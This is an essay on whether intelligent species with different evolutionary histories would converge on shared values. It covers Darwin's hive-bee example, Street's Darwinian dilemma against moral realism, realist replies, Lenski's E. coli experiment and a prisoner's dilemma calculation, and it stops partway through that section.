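# Would different intelligent species come to share values, and may one change another's?

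## What convergence, contingency and progress mean

Every known morality comes from humans, who descend from social primates, raise children who stay helpless for years, and depend on people outside their families for most of what they need. Philosophers have long asked whether an intelligent species with a different body and a different past would arrive at the same morality, or at least at one that humans could recognise as a morality. Darwin thought that a species' morality would depend on how it was reared, and that in a species reared like hive bees, sisters would consider it a duty to kill their brothers. Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being.

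A reader of AskPhilosophers, a website where academic philosophers answer questions from the public, asked whether a species could evolve with radically different values, and whether it would be wrong. Greenberg (2011) replied that the answer depends on what morality is. If morality consists of standards for all rational beings, biology makes no difference to it. If it is a way for members of a species or culture to manage their relations with one another, it could vary a great deal. Greenberg imagines a culture in which showing any sign of pain is wrong.

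That reader asked two questions at once, and a third usually comes with them. Whether two species would agree is a prediction about minds. Whether one of them would be right is a question about morality, and agreement cannot answer it. Dancy (2011) remarks in *Moral realism* that people cannot make an act right by agreeing that it is right, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is safe. Whether one species may change the other is a question about permission. In a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a species called the Babyeaters thinks it has a duty to eat most of its own children. A human who met them could be certain that they are wrong and still doubt that anyone may rewrite their minds. Someone who thinks no morality is truer than any other might still want to stop them.

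### Values, contingency and reflection

A value is something a being cares about or judges worth pursuing, as distinct from what it believes about the facts. A terminal value is one it holds for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Much apparent moral agreement is about means. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the far future would come to aim at the same good, uses bodily health as an example. Hedonists think a life goes well when it feels good, and preference theorists think it goes well when people get what they want. Both want people to be healthy, but neither thinks health is good in itself.

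A contingent value is one that a species would have lacked had its history gone differently. Forethought considers one explanation on which modern liberal values may be contingent. If China had had the industrial revolution, values today might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. How contingent a value looks depends on how much of history one imagines changed. Humans would still love their children if any war had ended differently, but they might not if human biology had parents release a million eggs and leave them, and species can differ by that much. A contingent value can still spread, since a species could acquire it by accident and then press it on all its neighbours.

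Reflection means revising one's values in light of facts, argument and consistency. Ideal reflection is the imagined limit of this process, where a being knows every relevant fact and makes no mistakes. Philosophers use a limit like this to separate shallow disputes from deep ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls disagreements "radical" only if they would persist even in the best circumstances an inquirer could hope for.

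There may be no single answer to what a species would value on reflection. A reflecting being has to decide how much weight to give its first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far it is willing to move from its starting point. Forethought calls these choices free parameters, and facts and logic alone do not seem to settle them. Wei Dai, in *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*, takes seriously the possibility that a person's conclusions could depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, or on whether they had drunk a cup of coffee.

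### What two species could agree on

Convergence, strictly, means that beings with different starting values come to hold the same ones. Writers also use the word for any growth of agreement, so it helps to specify the kind of agreement. Two species might come to behave alike. They might accept the same rules of cooperation, such as keeping promises and not taking what others have stored. They might share terminal values, meaning the things they value for their own sake. Or their values might differ now, but their nature might be such that ideal reflection would lead them to the same ones.

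Species can agree on rules while holding quite different terminal values. Suppose one species wants as much music as possible and another wants as many descendants as possible. Both need partners who honour contracts, and both punish theft. A visitor who saw only their markets would think them morally alike, but they would disagree about how to use a spare planet. Forethought expects something similar of human moral views. People with rival theories may all give priority to curing easy diseases and ending extreme poverty, but have no further priorities in common. Greater power widens the gap. A life tuned for pleasure alone might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which a preference theorist would not want for anyone. Agreement between species that are still struggling to feed themselves is therefore weak evidence of what each would do with abundance.

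Societies may also share basic principles but reach different moral judgements. Some accept polygamy and others condemn it, but if their conditions differ, both judgements might follow from the same principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation to John Mackie, who thought it mattered little. It is at least a reason not to infer alien values too quickly from alien customs.

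Having similar values today is also weak evidence that people would agree after reflection. Forethought compares this to two people who start at the same spot and each walk in any direction. After ten metres they are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart, and Forethought adds that humans have so far done little moral reflection. The comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people towards the same conclusions. If good arguments do lead everyone to the same values, more reflection would bring people closer together. The dispute about convergence is mostly about whether good arguments have this effect.

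### How agreement comes about

The same agreement can have very different causes, and what an observer may infer from it depends on the cause.

| Cause | How it works | What it tends to align | Does it suggest that the shared values are right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar selection | Species that face the same problems of group life evolve similar dispositions | Conduct and rules of cooperation, perhaps some terminal values | Disputed, since selection rewards whatever helps survival |
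| Reasoning | Each species removes errors and inconsistencies from its own views | Values after reflection, if the starting points allow it | Disputed, since the starting points may have been close |
| Discovery of moral truth | Each species finds the same moral facts | Moral beliefs, and conduct where belief brings motivation | Yes, by definition |
| Bargaining | Each side gives up something for something it wants more | Conduct and rules; terminal values stay as they were | No |
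| Conquest or pressure | The stronger side punishes dissent and teaches the young | Conduct at first, terminal values perhaps later | No |

Bargaining is a borderline case. In Forethought's example, Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both then behave differently without changing what they value. Wei Dai's *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives* therefore excludes such bargains and counts only agreement about what to value.

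Conquest can also change what people value over time. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US federal government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought compares this with the countries that gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. Britain's cause was good, but the same pressure could have spread a bad one, so the fact that other countries gave in is no evidence of whether the cause was good.

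Milder influences can also bring people to agree without showing that they are right. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people in a dark room a spot of light that seemed to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgements converged when they had to describe them to the group. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, uses the experiment against philosophers who infer moral truth from growing moral agreement. These philosophers would have to show that people came to agree because the arguments were sound, since fear of standing out or the silencing of minorities would also produce agreement.

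Bernard Williams had drawn the contrast with science in 1985. If two species independently arrived at the same mass for the electron, the best explanation would involve the electron. He accepted that ethical views might also converge, at least among humans, but denied that the way things are would have guided them there. Hassan notes that this is only a thesis until it is supported by another plausible account of how the agreement arose. The table lists several. Which one fits a particular case depends on its history, which nobody knows for other species.

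### Moral progress

Moral progress means a change in values or conduct for the better, by a standard that the speaker must state. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), a book on whether social change favours moral improvement, accepts Dale Jamieson's similarly minimal definition that things get morally better or right acts become more common. Ruth Macklin gave a more specific definition in 1977, on which a society progresses as it becomes less tolerant of human suffering and recognises human dignity more fully. Sauer agrees that both changes are improvements, but thinks this is a conclusion that needs moral argument, not part of what "moral progress" means. The difference between the definitions matters more when we compare species, because both of Macklin's principles concern the treatment of human beings and cannot be used to judge a species that has never met one.

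Sauer uses a schema by the philosopher Dan Egonsson, in which a claim of progress must specify who has progressed, in what respect, and compared with what. "US society has become less racist over the past fifty years" specifies all three, but leaves open whether Americans adopted new values or began to live up to old ones. Sauer suspects, as does Michele Moody-Adams, that the latter is far more common. Moody-Adams also holds that progress is always local. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) explains this as the view that one can assess progress only relative to a particular moral standard or concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but local, open-ended and non-linear.

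Whether a change counts as progress can depend on the standard used to judge it. Few people regard the shrinking of families over two centuries as a moral disaster. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, arguably should, because Forethought estimates that more than a billion people would now live in the United States if its fertility rate had never dropped below four.

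Convergence and progress are independent, and species can converge on something bad. People who suffered from discrimination made many of their gains through protest, persuasion and strikes. Chickens, of which humans kill about 200 million a day, can do none of these things. Two species could negotiate fair terms with each other while also learning from each other to farm a third species that could not object. They would agree more than before, but they would have become worse by any standard that gives weight to the third species' interests.

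Progress can also make species less alike. One species might care most about sparing others pain and another about keeping its word, though both have been lax for centuries. As they learn to live up to their values, the first breaks promises that would hurt someone, while the second keeps its promises regardless of the hurt. Each has improved by its own standard, but they now act less alike than they did when both were lax.

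### Realism, antirealism and constructivism

Moral realism is the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are or would be on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses a wider definition, which requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Hassan adds that their truth must not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices, and some such condition is needed to compare species. Moral antirealism is the denial of moral realism. Non-cognitivists are antirealists because they think moral claims express feelings or commitments, and error theorists because they think the facts these claims purport to report do not exist. Constructivists accept that there are moral truths, but think that what a being has reason to do follows from its own values once they are made coherent. Philosophers classify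 these views differently, and some count constructivists as realists.

Constructivists disagree about whether there is something one has to value if one values anything at all, as the blog Philosophy Etc (2009) puts the question. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think there is. She argues that whoever values any end also values the capacity to choose ends, and to be coherent must value it in others too. Humean constructivists such as Sharon Street disagree. On her view, a being's reasons depend on the values it happens to start from, so a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering would have reason to torture people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) discusses this example.

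Moral realists have the most obvious reason to expect other species to agree, since they think there are moral facts for every species to find. In *The ethics of ET*, Mulgan describes a strong version of realism, non-naturalism, which holds that science cannot discover moral facts but any sufficiently sophisticated agent would see them and act on them. Humans might not like what those facts require. Mulgan suggests that we see no sign of aliens because every species able to fill the galaxy first learns some value that stops it, such as leaving the universe alone. A naturalist who derives ethics from a species' evolved nature should instead expect aliens with a different nature to have different moral facts, so they and humans could hold different values and both be right.

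Even if the same moral truth holds for everyone, some minds may not find it. Dancy says that honest and careful thought about what to do can still go wrong. Forethought adds that motivation can be an obstacle too. If believing that something is wrong necessarily moves people to avoid it, they may prefer not to find out. If the belief does not necessarily move them, they may find out and carry on as before. Wei Dai's *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives* includes an intermediate case, in which most intelligent beings can discover moral facts with one part of their minds, but that part does not fully control what they do. Such species would share some values and also keep distinctive values of their own.

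Antirealism does not entail that minds will differ in their values. Forethought thinks exact agreement is unlikely without moral facts to aim at, because so many details of a moral view would depend on each being's starting point. But Kantian constructivists expect all minds to agree to the extent that they are rational, and admit that real minds are not fully rational. Humean constructivists think agreement is possible but not guaranteed by the nature of reason. On their view, two species that evolved under similar pressures might start with nearly the same values and reach the same conclusions through reflection, without moral facts playing any part.

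## How evolutionary history could shape a species' values

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any intelligent social animal would develop a conscience, though not necessarily the same one as humans. First, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and help them. Second, once its memory is good enough, it keeps recalling times when a passing impulse such as hunger overcame a social instinct. These memories are painful because the social instinct remains after the impulse has passed. Third, language lets the group tell each member how to act for the common good. Fourth, habit strengthens these tendencies.

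On Darwin's account, an animal feels that it ought to follow its more lasting instincts, and these differ between species. He gave the example of humans reared like hive bees. Unmarried women would feel a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Real worker bees do kill their brother drones, and queens kill their daughter queens. Darwin thought natural selection had favoured this hatred between close relatives because it served the community. A bee with human intelligence would have a conscience that worked much like a human's. If she spared a brother on a moment's impulse, she would presumably feel guilty later.

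### Cobbe, Sidgwick and the superior bee

The Victorian philosopher Frances Power Cobbe reviewed Darwin's book in the year it came out. She accepted evolution as God's way of creating but rejected Darwin's account of morals. In "Darwinism in Morals", reprinted in Alison Stone's collection *Frances Power Cobbe*, she held instead that one moral law binds all free agents in the universe, that humans know it by intuition, and that its basic principles would have been the same however humans had evolved. If Darwin was right, she wrote, conscience corresponds to nothing lasting outside us. It would be the "provincial prejudice" of one small world, and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it.

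Cobbe also feared what would happen if people believed Darwin's theory. Evolution had probably left humans with dispositions to compete and to trample on the weak, and she thought that only a morality from outside nature could resist them. In *Agnostic morality* (1883), she recalled telling Darwin that general acceptance of his doctrine would mean the end of human virtue, and said that ten more years of observation had made her surer of this. Darwin replied in his second edition that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak. Neither remark bears on whether the theory is true, since a true theory may still do harm.

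In 1872 the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed a volume of Cobbe's essays and tried to soften the bee example. He suggested that a "superior bee" would surely want a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin doubted it. Many of the peoples he called savages had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, by polyandry (one woman having several husbands) and by promiscuity, so human intelligence had not reliably led to a milder solution. He replied to Cobbe that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of their community, so a bee who acted on them would not be reversing social duty.

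The two answers are hard to reconcile, as Lillehammer points out in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*. If the good of the community justifies the bees' conduct, it also justifies female infanticide wherever infanticide serves the community, and Darwin probably did not want to approve of that. He never explained when a change of circumstances makes different conduct right and when it only makes people think it right. Cobbe had charged that his theory left no room for that distinction, so he left her challenge largely unanswered.

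Lillehammer also notes that Darwin did not distinguish an individual's external circumstances from its internal ones. Humans who moved into hives with their present bodies and feelings would hate living there, and probably would not start killing their brothers. Darwin's example works only if instincts change along with living conditions, which takes many generations of selection.

### From selection to considered judgement

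Modern philosophers have developed the bee example into a more careful argument. The biological part, from Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced humans' basic evaluative tendencies.
2. Those tendencies have strongly influenced the judgements that humans make when they reflect.
3. So if selection had favoured very different tendencies, humans' considered judgements would also have been very different, in loosely corresponding ways.

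A basic evaluative tendency is an unreflective pull towards something that seems called for. A bird may feel such a pull to feed its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel one to help a companion who has groomed it. A full judgement requires language and the ability to step back from the pull and question it. Street separates the two because natural selection works only on inherited traits. She finds it implausible that anyone inherits the judgement that one ought to return favours, since people who differ about it probably do so because of culture or upbringing. But our ancestors could well have inherited the pull to return favours for much of evolutionary history.

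Street supports the first premise by comparing the judgements people make with those they could have made. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that a kindness is a reason to be kind in return, and that a deliberate injury is a reason to shun or punish the person responsible. The opposite judgements are logically just as possible. A creature could think that an injury was a reason to seek out and reward the attacker, but it would leave few descendants. She adds that chimpanzees, our close relatives, seem to have simpler versions of several of the common human tendencies.

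This is good evidence that human values suit creatures who live as humans do, but weaker evidence that genes are the reason. A society that taught its members to reward attackers would soon suffer for it, so cultural learning could also eliminate many of the opposite judgements. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. The distinction between genes and culture matters less for predicting what other species value, because lasting values would have to suit the species' way of life in either case.

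### Lions, bonobos and social insects

Street illustrates the conclusion with three ways humans might have evolved. If they had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that circumstances required them to kill offspring that were not their own. Females would not much hold it against the killer and would soon accept him as a mate. If they had evolved more like bonobos, they would feel that all kinds of occasions called for sex with all kinds of partners. If they had evolved more like social insects, they might be overwhelmingly devoted to the community and value their own survival only so far as it was useful to everyone else.

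The behaviour that selection favours depends partly on how a species breeds. A lioness nursing cubs does not usually mate, so a male who has just taken over a group can breed sooner if he kills the cubs that another male fathered. Selection would favour the killing much less if lionesses bred again just as quickly with living cubs. Bonobo females mate with many males, so a male has little way of telling which infants are his, and would risk killing his own if he killed infants. Most worker bees never breed and can pass on their genes only through relatives. Selection can therefore favour a worker who dies for the hive, depending on how closely she is related to those she saves.

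The length of parental care should also affect a species' values. Darwin thought that sociability grew mainly out of the affection between parents and young, in species whose young stay with their parents for a long time. A species whose young hatch alone and never meet a parent would lack this starting point. It might still become social, perhaps because its members hunted better in packs, but we would have less reason to expect it to be tender towards the helpless. Darwin also observed that social animals feel sympathy for their own group rather than their whole species, and that herds sometimes drive out or gore a wounded member.

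Brood size is also likely to influence a species' values. Human parents have few children and spend years raising each one, so those who took a child's death lightly would tend to leave fewer descendants. In a species that spawns thousands of young and loses nearly all of them, a parent who mourned every one could do little else. Its members might think their young matter only after surviving their first season, and then love the survivors as much as human parents love their children. Humans would find this indifference to the very young monstrous, and members of that species might find human grief over a newborn equally hard to understand.

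### How far reflection can override a tendency

The second premise is easier to doubt than the first. Street thinks people can notice that they feel pulled to do something, decide that the tendency is bad and fight it. She thinks selection probably favoured very flexible judgement, with strong predispositions only about core matters such as survival, offspring and dealings with others.

Humans have rejected some of the tendencies she lists. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune mentions that Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, that Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and that most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. But people cannot help thinking it bad to starve, to have their legs broken or to be shunned by everyone they know. Skarsaune infers that selection has influenced human values mainly through pleasure and pain,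 and has influenced other values less.

These examples show that doctrine can depart from instinct, but people who accept a doctrine do not always lose the instinct. Christianity teaches forgiveness, for example, yet Christians have continued to take revenge throughout its history. People who do overcome a tendency usually rely on something else they already care about. Someone who stops favouring their own group may have realised that strangers suffer just as their friends do, but this affects them only because they already care whether their friends suffer. Whether a species can reason its way out of a tendency therefore depends on what else it values.

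To become a reformer, Sidgwick's superior bee would need to see another way for the hive to flourish and have some concern that counted against killing drones, such as sympathy for her brothers or a dislike of waste. If she had both, she might well become one. If she cared only about the hive, she would stop killing drones when it no longer helped, but would see nothing to regret in the earlier deaths. Lion-like people might be easier to reform, because mothers would feed and protect their young and could come to see that this care gave them a reason to condemn the males who killed their young.

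From Street's premises, we can therefore predict where a species' moral thinking would start more confidently than where it would end. Two species with different instincts could come to share more values if each had some concern that the other's arguments could appeal to, but their biology doesn't guarantee this.

### Whether a contingent value can be true

So far the argument concerns only what creatures would believe. It challenges moral knowledge only if we add that the moral facts would have stayed the same while the beliefs changed. Lillehammer calls the result the contingency challenge and finds a recent version in Richard Joyce's work on the evolution of morality. Suppose killing one's brother is wrong, and would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. Humans who had evolved like bees would have approved of it. The process that gave us our moral beliefs could then easily have given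 us false ones, so it is not clear why we should trust the ones we have.

But a belief can be contingent and still be well founded. Humans who had evolved more like bees might never have grasped higher mathematics, but that is no reason to doubt our mathematics. Sidgwick thought that a few self-evident moral axioms were as secure as geometry. If he was right, bee-like humans who missed these axioms would be ignorant of moral truths. Showing that we could have believed otherwise is therefore not enough to discredit a belief. We also need to know whether the process that produced the belief had anything to do with its truth.

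Lillehammer distinguishes the contingency challenge, that we might easily have believed something else, from the inflexibility challenge, that we would hold a belief even if it were false. Suppose every intelligent species had to trust trading partners, and selection led all of them to value honesty. The contingency challenge would not apply, because humans could not easily have valued something else. But if every species would have valued honesty whether or not it was good, their agreement would not be evidence that it is good.

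### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues against realists about value in general, not only about morality. These realists hold that some truths about value do not depend on our attitudes, among which she counts desires and unreflective feelings. She asks them how these truths are related to the selective pressures that shaped human values. Realists can either assert or deny a relation, and she argues that neither answer is acceptable.

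Suppose selection's influence on our values has no relation to which value judgements are true. Letting selection shape one's values is then like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Because the range of possible value judgements is enormous, it would take an astonishing coincidence for the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce to also be the true ones. Without that coincidence, most of our value judgements are probably false, a conclusion Street finds too sceptical to accept.

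A realist may say that reasoning has corrected for the influence of natural selection on our values. Street agrees that reasoning has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it is independent of that influence. To examine one value, a person has to rely on others, which have the same history. If selection contaminated all the values we started with, then it also contaminated the ones we use to correct the rest.

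Lillehammer thinks this gives up on reflection too early. We need not accept that all our beliefs are contaminated, and we can use what we learn about their causes to correct the worst of them. People who discover that their distrust of foreigners once helped their ancestors to favour relatives may well trust that feeling less. This fairly describes how people improve their views, but it assumes that some of their values are sound to begin with. A realist who has said that selection bears no relation to moral truth still has to explain why any of those values would be sound.

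Street thinks realists do better to say that selection and truths about value are related. The most obvious relation is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, which she calls the tracking account. Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Because the tracking account is a claim about why certain traits spread, it has to compete with other scientific explanations.

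Her own explanation, the adaptive link account, is that value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting circumstances with useful responses. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us works in a similar way, though a person can reflect on it and revise it. It leads people to return help, which benefits them whether or not the judgement is true.

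Street gives three reasons to prefer the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it needs no independent truths about value. It also explains the mechanism more clearly. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but moral truths of the kind non-naturalists believe in have no effects, so it is unclear what would happen to an animal that failed to notice one. Knowing a truth is also not always useful. For example, most animals would only waste energy on an organ for detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves.

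The third reason to prefer the adaptive link account is that it explains more. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and many now think this tendency is mistaken. Realists cannot say that it spread because it was true. The adaptive link account says it spread because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. The account also explains why nobody thinks we have a reason to scream at an object because it is purple, since thinking so never brought any advantage. The realist answer, that no such reason exists, leaves us as puzzled as before.

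Some realists try to avoid the choice. Naturalists say that moral facts are certain natural facts, which our ancestors could have detected as they detected predators. Street replies that we must use our existing moral judgements to work out which natural facts these are, so the same problem returns. Others suggest that moral insight was a by-product of some other ability, as our ability to do astrophysics was. Street thinks that moral insight, like the human eye, is too specialised to have arisen by accident. Astrophysics is specialised too, but it builds on simpler abilities to model the physical world, which were useful because they were accurate. Realists would have to find a similar basis for moral insight. General reasoning is the natural candidate, provided that reasoning alone can reach moral truths.

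Street concludes that we should give up realism for constructivism or some other view on which truths about value depend on the values we have. On such a view, it is no coincidence that breaking our bones is bad and that selection led us to think so. We can still make mistakes, since a judgement may conflict with our other values, but nothing was valuable until there were creatures who valued things.

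### Does the argument undermine too much?

Selection also shaped the brains we use to do physics. In 1876 Sidgwick objected that if a long process of development were enough to discredit the moral faculty, it would discredit every other faculty too, including those we need to follow the argument. Lillehammer disagrees because he thinks the challenge to morality depends on how easily the content of our moral beliefs could have been different, whereas beliefs about simple arithmetic or ordinary objects would probably have been much the same in a wide range of creatures.

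Street's answer is more direct. We can explain why it was useful to value one's children by saying only that parents who did so left more children, but we can't explain why it was useful to believe that a predator was approaching without mentioning predators. Science can therefore start from largely accurate beliefs. However, Street thinks her dilemma also applies to realism about what we ought to believe, and her case for the adaptive link account relies on standards such as simplicity. She can keep these standards if they too depend on our attitudes. Realists who share them would still have to answer her, but she could no longer claim that the standards hold for every possible mind.

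A related objection is that antirealists also rely on values contaminated by evolution when they argue for antirealism. In reply, Street imagines an alien investigator whose views about how to act have nothing in common with ours. She assumes that the alien would share our standards of evidence, so it could still become an antirealist for the same reasons we might. If so, the two species would agree about the nature of value but disagree about almost everything they considered valuable.

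### Third-factor replies

The most developed realist reply is that our values could be related to moral truths even if our ancestors never detected those truths. A third factor might explain both why we hold certain values and why those values are largely correct. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is good. Selection favours creatures who value what helps them survive, so on this assumption their values will tend to be right.

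Skarsaune instead starts from pleasure and pain, supposing that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for whoever feels it. Selection made our ancestors enjoy food, sex, social standing and their children's welfare, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them more vigorously. People also came to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good, these judgements are mostly true, because the things do bring pleasure. Selection thus made these things good, by making them pleasant, and also led people to believe they were good. Skarsaune calls this a pre-established harmony.

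Skarsaune accepts that if pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then many or most of our value judgements are false. We would be wrong to think we have a reason to take an aspirin for a headache, or not to hit ourselves with a hammer. He denies that this counts against realism, because anyone should accept that if we are wrong about pleasure and pain, we are wrong about a great deal.

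Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She asks whether a sensation can be a pain if the creature feeling it does not mind it at all. If so, it is hard to see what is bad about that pain. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If a drug made them enjoy the sensation, wanting more of it would hardly be a mistake. But if a sensation is a pain only when the creature minds it, then the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, whereas realists set out to defend evaluative truths that are independent of such attitudes.

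Skarsaune replies that Street has defined realism too strictly. Disliking a sensation is different from judging it to be bad, and an animal without concepts can only dislike it. Realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel claimed that the badness of pain was independent of what anyone believed about it, not that it was independent of whether anyone disliked it. On their view, a person in agony who sincerely judged that the pain was not bad would be wrong. Skarsaune seems right about what these realists meant, and Street's argument about pain does not refute their view.

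We can still ask why we should believe that pain is bad in the realist's sense. Street points out that selection would have led us to think so whether or not it was true. Skarsaune shows that realists can consistently accept evolution and claim moral knowledge, but he does not independently support the assumption about pleasure and pain on which that knowledge rests. He also concedes that selection may have misled us where pleasure and pain have less influence, and that how far it did so is partly an empirical question. Michael Huemer looks to the history of moral reform for evidence that something other than selection has shaped our moral beliefs.

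### Predicting other species' values

People on either side of this dispute about truth can predict that species with very different life cycles would start out with different values. A realist such as Cobbe could agree that intelligent bees would believe it right to kill their brothers, but add that the bees would be mistaken. By the same reasoning, if intelligence tends to evolve only in animals that live in groups and care for a few slow-growing young, many intelligent species may start out with values rather like ours.

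Agreement between very different species might be evidence for the tracking account, but agreement between species with such similar lives would not be. Suppose a bee-like species and a lion-like species had never met, and both had come to condemn killing close relatives' young, even where such killing had long helped the killers breed. The adaptive link account alone would not lead us to expect this. Realists could suggest that both species had discovered that such killing is wrong, though they would first have to rule out that each had extended some sympathy it already had. If instead the values of many species varied with their life cycles and reflection did little to change this, the tracking account would look even less plausible than it does now.

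Skarsaune's realism assumes that pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it. If so, whatever selection has led a species to enjoy is usually good for its members, and two species could value very different things while both being largely right about their own good. This would not settle how either should treat anyone else. A worker bee might take deep satisfaction in killing her brother. Her satisfaction would be good for her and his pain bad for him, but Skarsaune's assumption leaves open whether she has any reason to care about his pain.

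For Street, the answer depends on what else the bee values. If she would still be indifferent after considering all her other values, she is making no mistake, just as an ideally coherent Caligula would make none. Lillehammer starts from the values of the humans judging her. If the hive could be just as stable without the killing, the suffering is gratuitous, and humans can reasonably question the bees' belief that killing is a duty. If the hive would die out without it, human values may offer no clear guidance, and Lillehammer suggests withholding judgement until humans have to deal with such creatures.

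## Which values social evolution might produce in any species

However it breeds, a species that lives in groups and builds machines would have to divide what its members produce together, teach each generation what the last one learned, and deal with neighbours who could rob them. Selection might push very different species towards similar values if each of these problems has only one good solution. If a problem has several, accidents of history could determine which one a species ends up with.

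Biologists have long argued about how much of evolution is accident. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that anything like humans would appear again if the history of life were replayed a million times. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, thinks something like us was bound to appear. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean, according to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish from extreme environments. He thinks Earth offers a limited number of ways to survive, and only a few designs work for each. One of his examples in *Evolution* is the flagellar motor, a rotating structure that drives many microbes through water. Bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of life, evolved it separately.

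Biologists use the term convergent evolution when separate lineages evolve similar traits. Two species with the same trait can still value different things. Convergence also doesn't imply progress. According to *Wonderful Mind* (2023), Gould thought people had to recognise the role of chance before they would give up the idea that evolution advances towards creatures like us. But one can accept that eyes evolved many times without thinking that animals with eyes are better.

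Powell (2020), in *Contingency and Convergence*, asks whether convergent evolution can reveal laws that hold for life anywhere. He expects many of the mental abilities we share with other animals to be common on worlds with life. But he thinks the abilities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned, arose by luck and are probably rare. Technology depends on cumulative culture, so if he is right, technological species are few, and the members of each must have learned from one another for a very long time. That gives some reason to expect them to tolerate company and put some trust in what others tell them.

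### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The closest experiment to Gould's replay is one that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve almost identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They have lived ever since on a small daily ration of glucose, in a broth that also contains about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved a way to do so, and its citrate eaters soon took over the flask. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

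In 2008 Blount's team reported thawing frozen ancestors of the citrate eaters and letting them evolve again. The ability to eat citrate rarely reappeared, and only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, later put a copy of the crucial mutation into older strains. In the original ancestor it probably raised fitness by about 1 per cent, but other mutations helped more and crowded it out. It harmed 11 of 23 later strains, reducing the competitive fitness of five of those by more than a fifth. Adapting to glucose had, for a time, made the first step towards using a much larger food supply harmful.

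A species' morality could get stuck in a similar way. Where families have kept the peace for centuries by threatening revenge, the first family to give up revenge may suffer for it, even if everyone would be safer with courts.

The twelve populations had much in common, and all of them became better at living in their flasks. Blount and colleagues find that in replay experiments, overall performance often evolves more repeatably than the traits behind it. Populations that do equally well where they evolved often perform differently when the experimenter moves them to another environment. Less closely related lineages are also less likely to evolve the same solution. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger.

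Species from different planets would share no ancestor. We might expect each to have some way of living together, but we have less reason to expect the same feelings behind it, and still less to expect them to agree in conditions that neither evolved in, such as great abundance. Even this evidence comes from short runs. Michigan State University (2025) reports that Lenski once thought 2,000 generations was a lot. If he had stopped his experiment at 30,000 generations, he would have concluded that his bacteria do not evolve to eat citrate.

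### Repeated dealings

Game theory can be used to study more directly which kinds of conduct would benefit individuals in any species. In the prisoner's dilemma, two individuals each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single meeting, each individual scores more by cheating, whatever the other does.

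This can change if they may meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* of another, and that both follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other cheats, then cheat for ever. Each can expect these totals:

- from always cooperating: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- from cheating now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when *w*, the chance of another round, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, cooperation brings 30 and cheating 14. With a 20 per cent chance, cooperation brings 3.75 and cheating 5.25, so cooperation breaks down.

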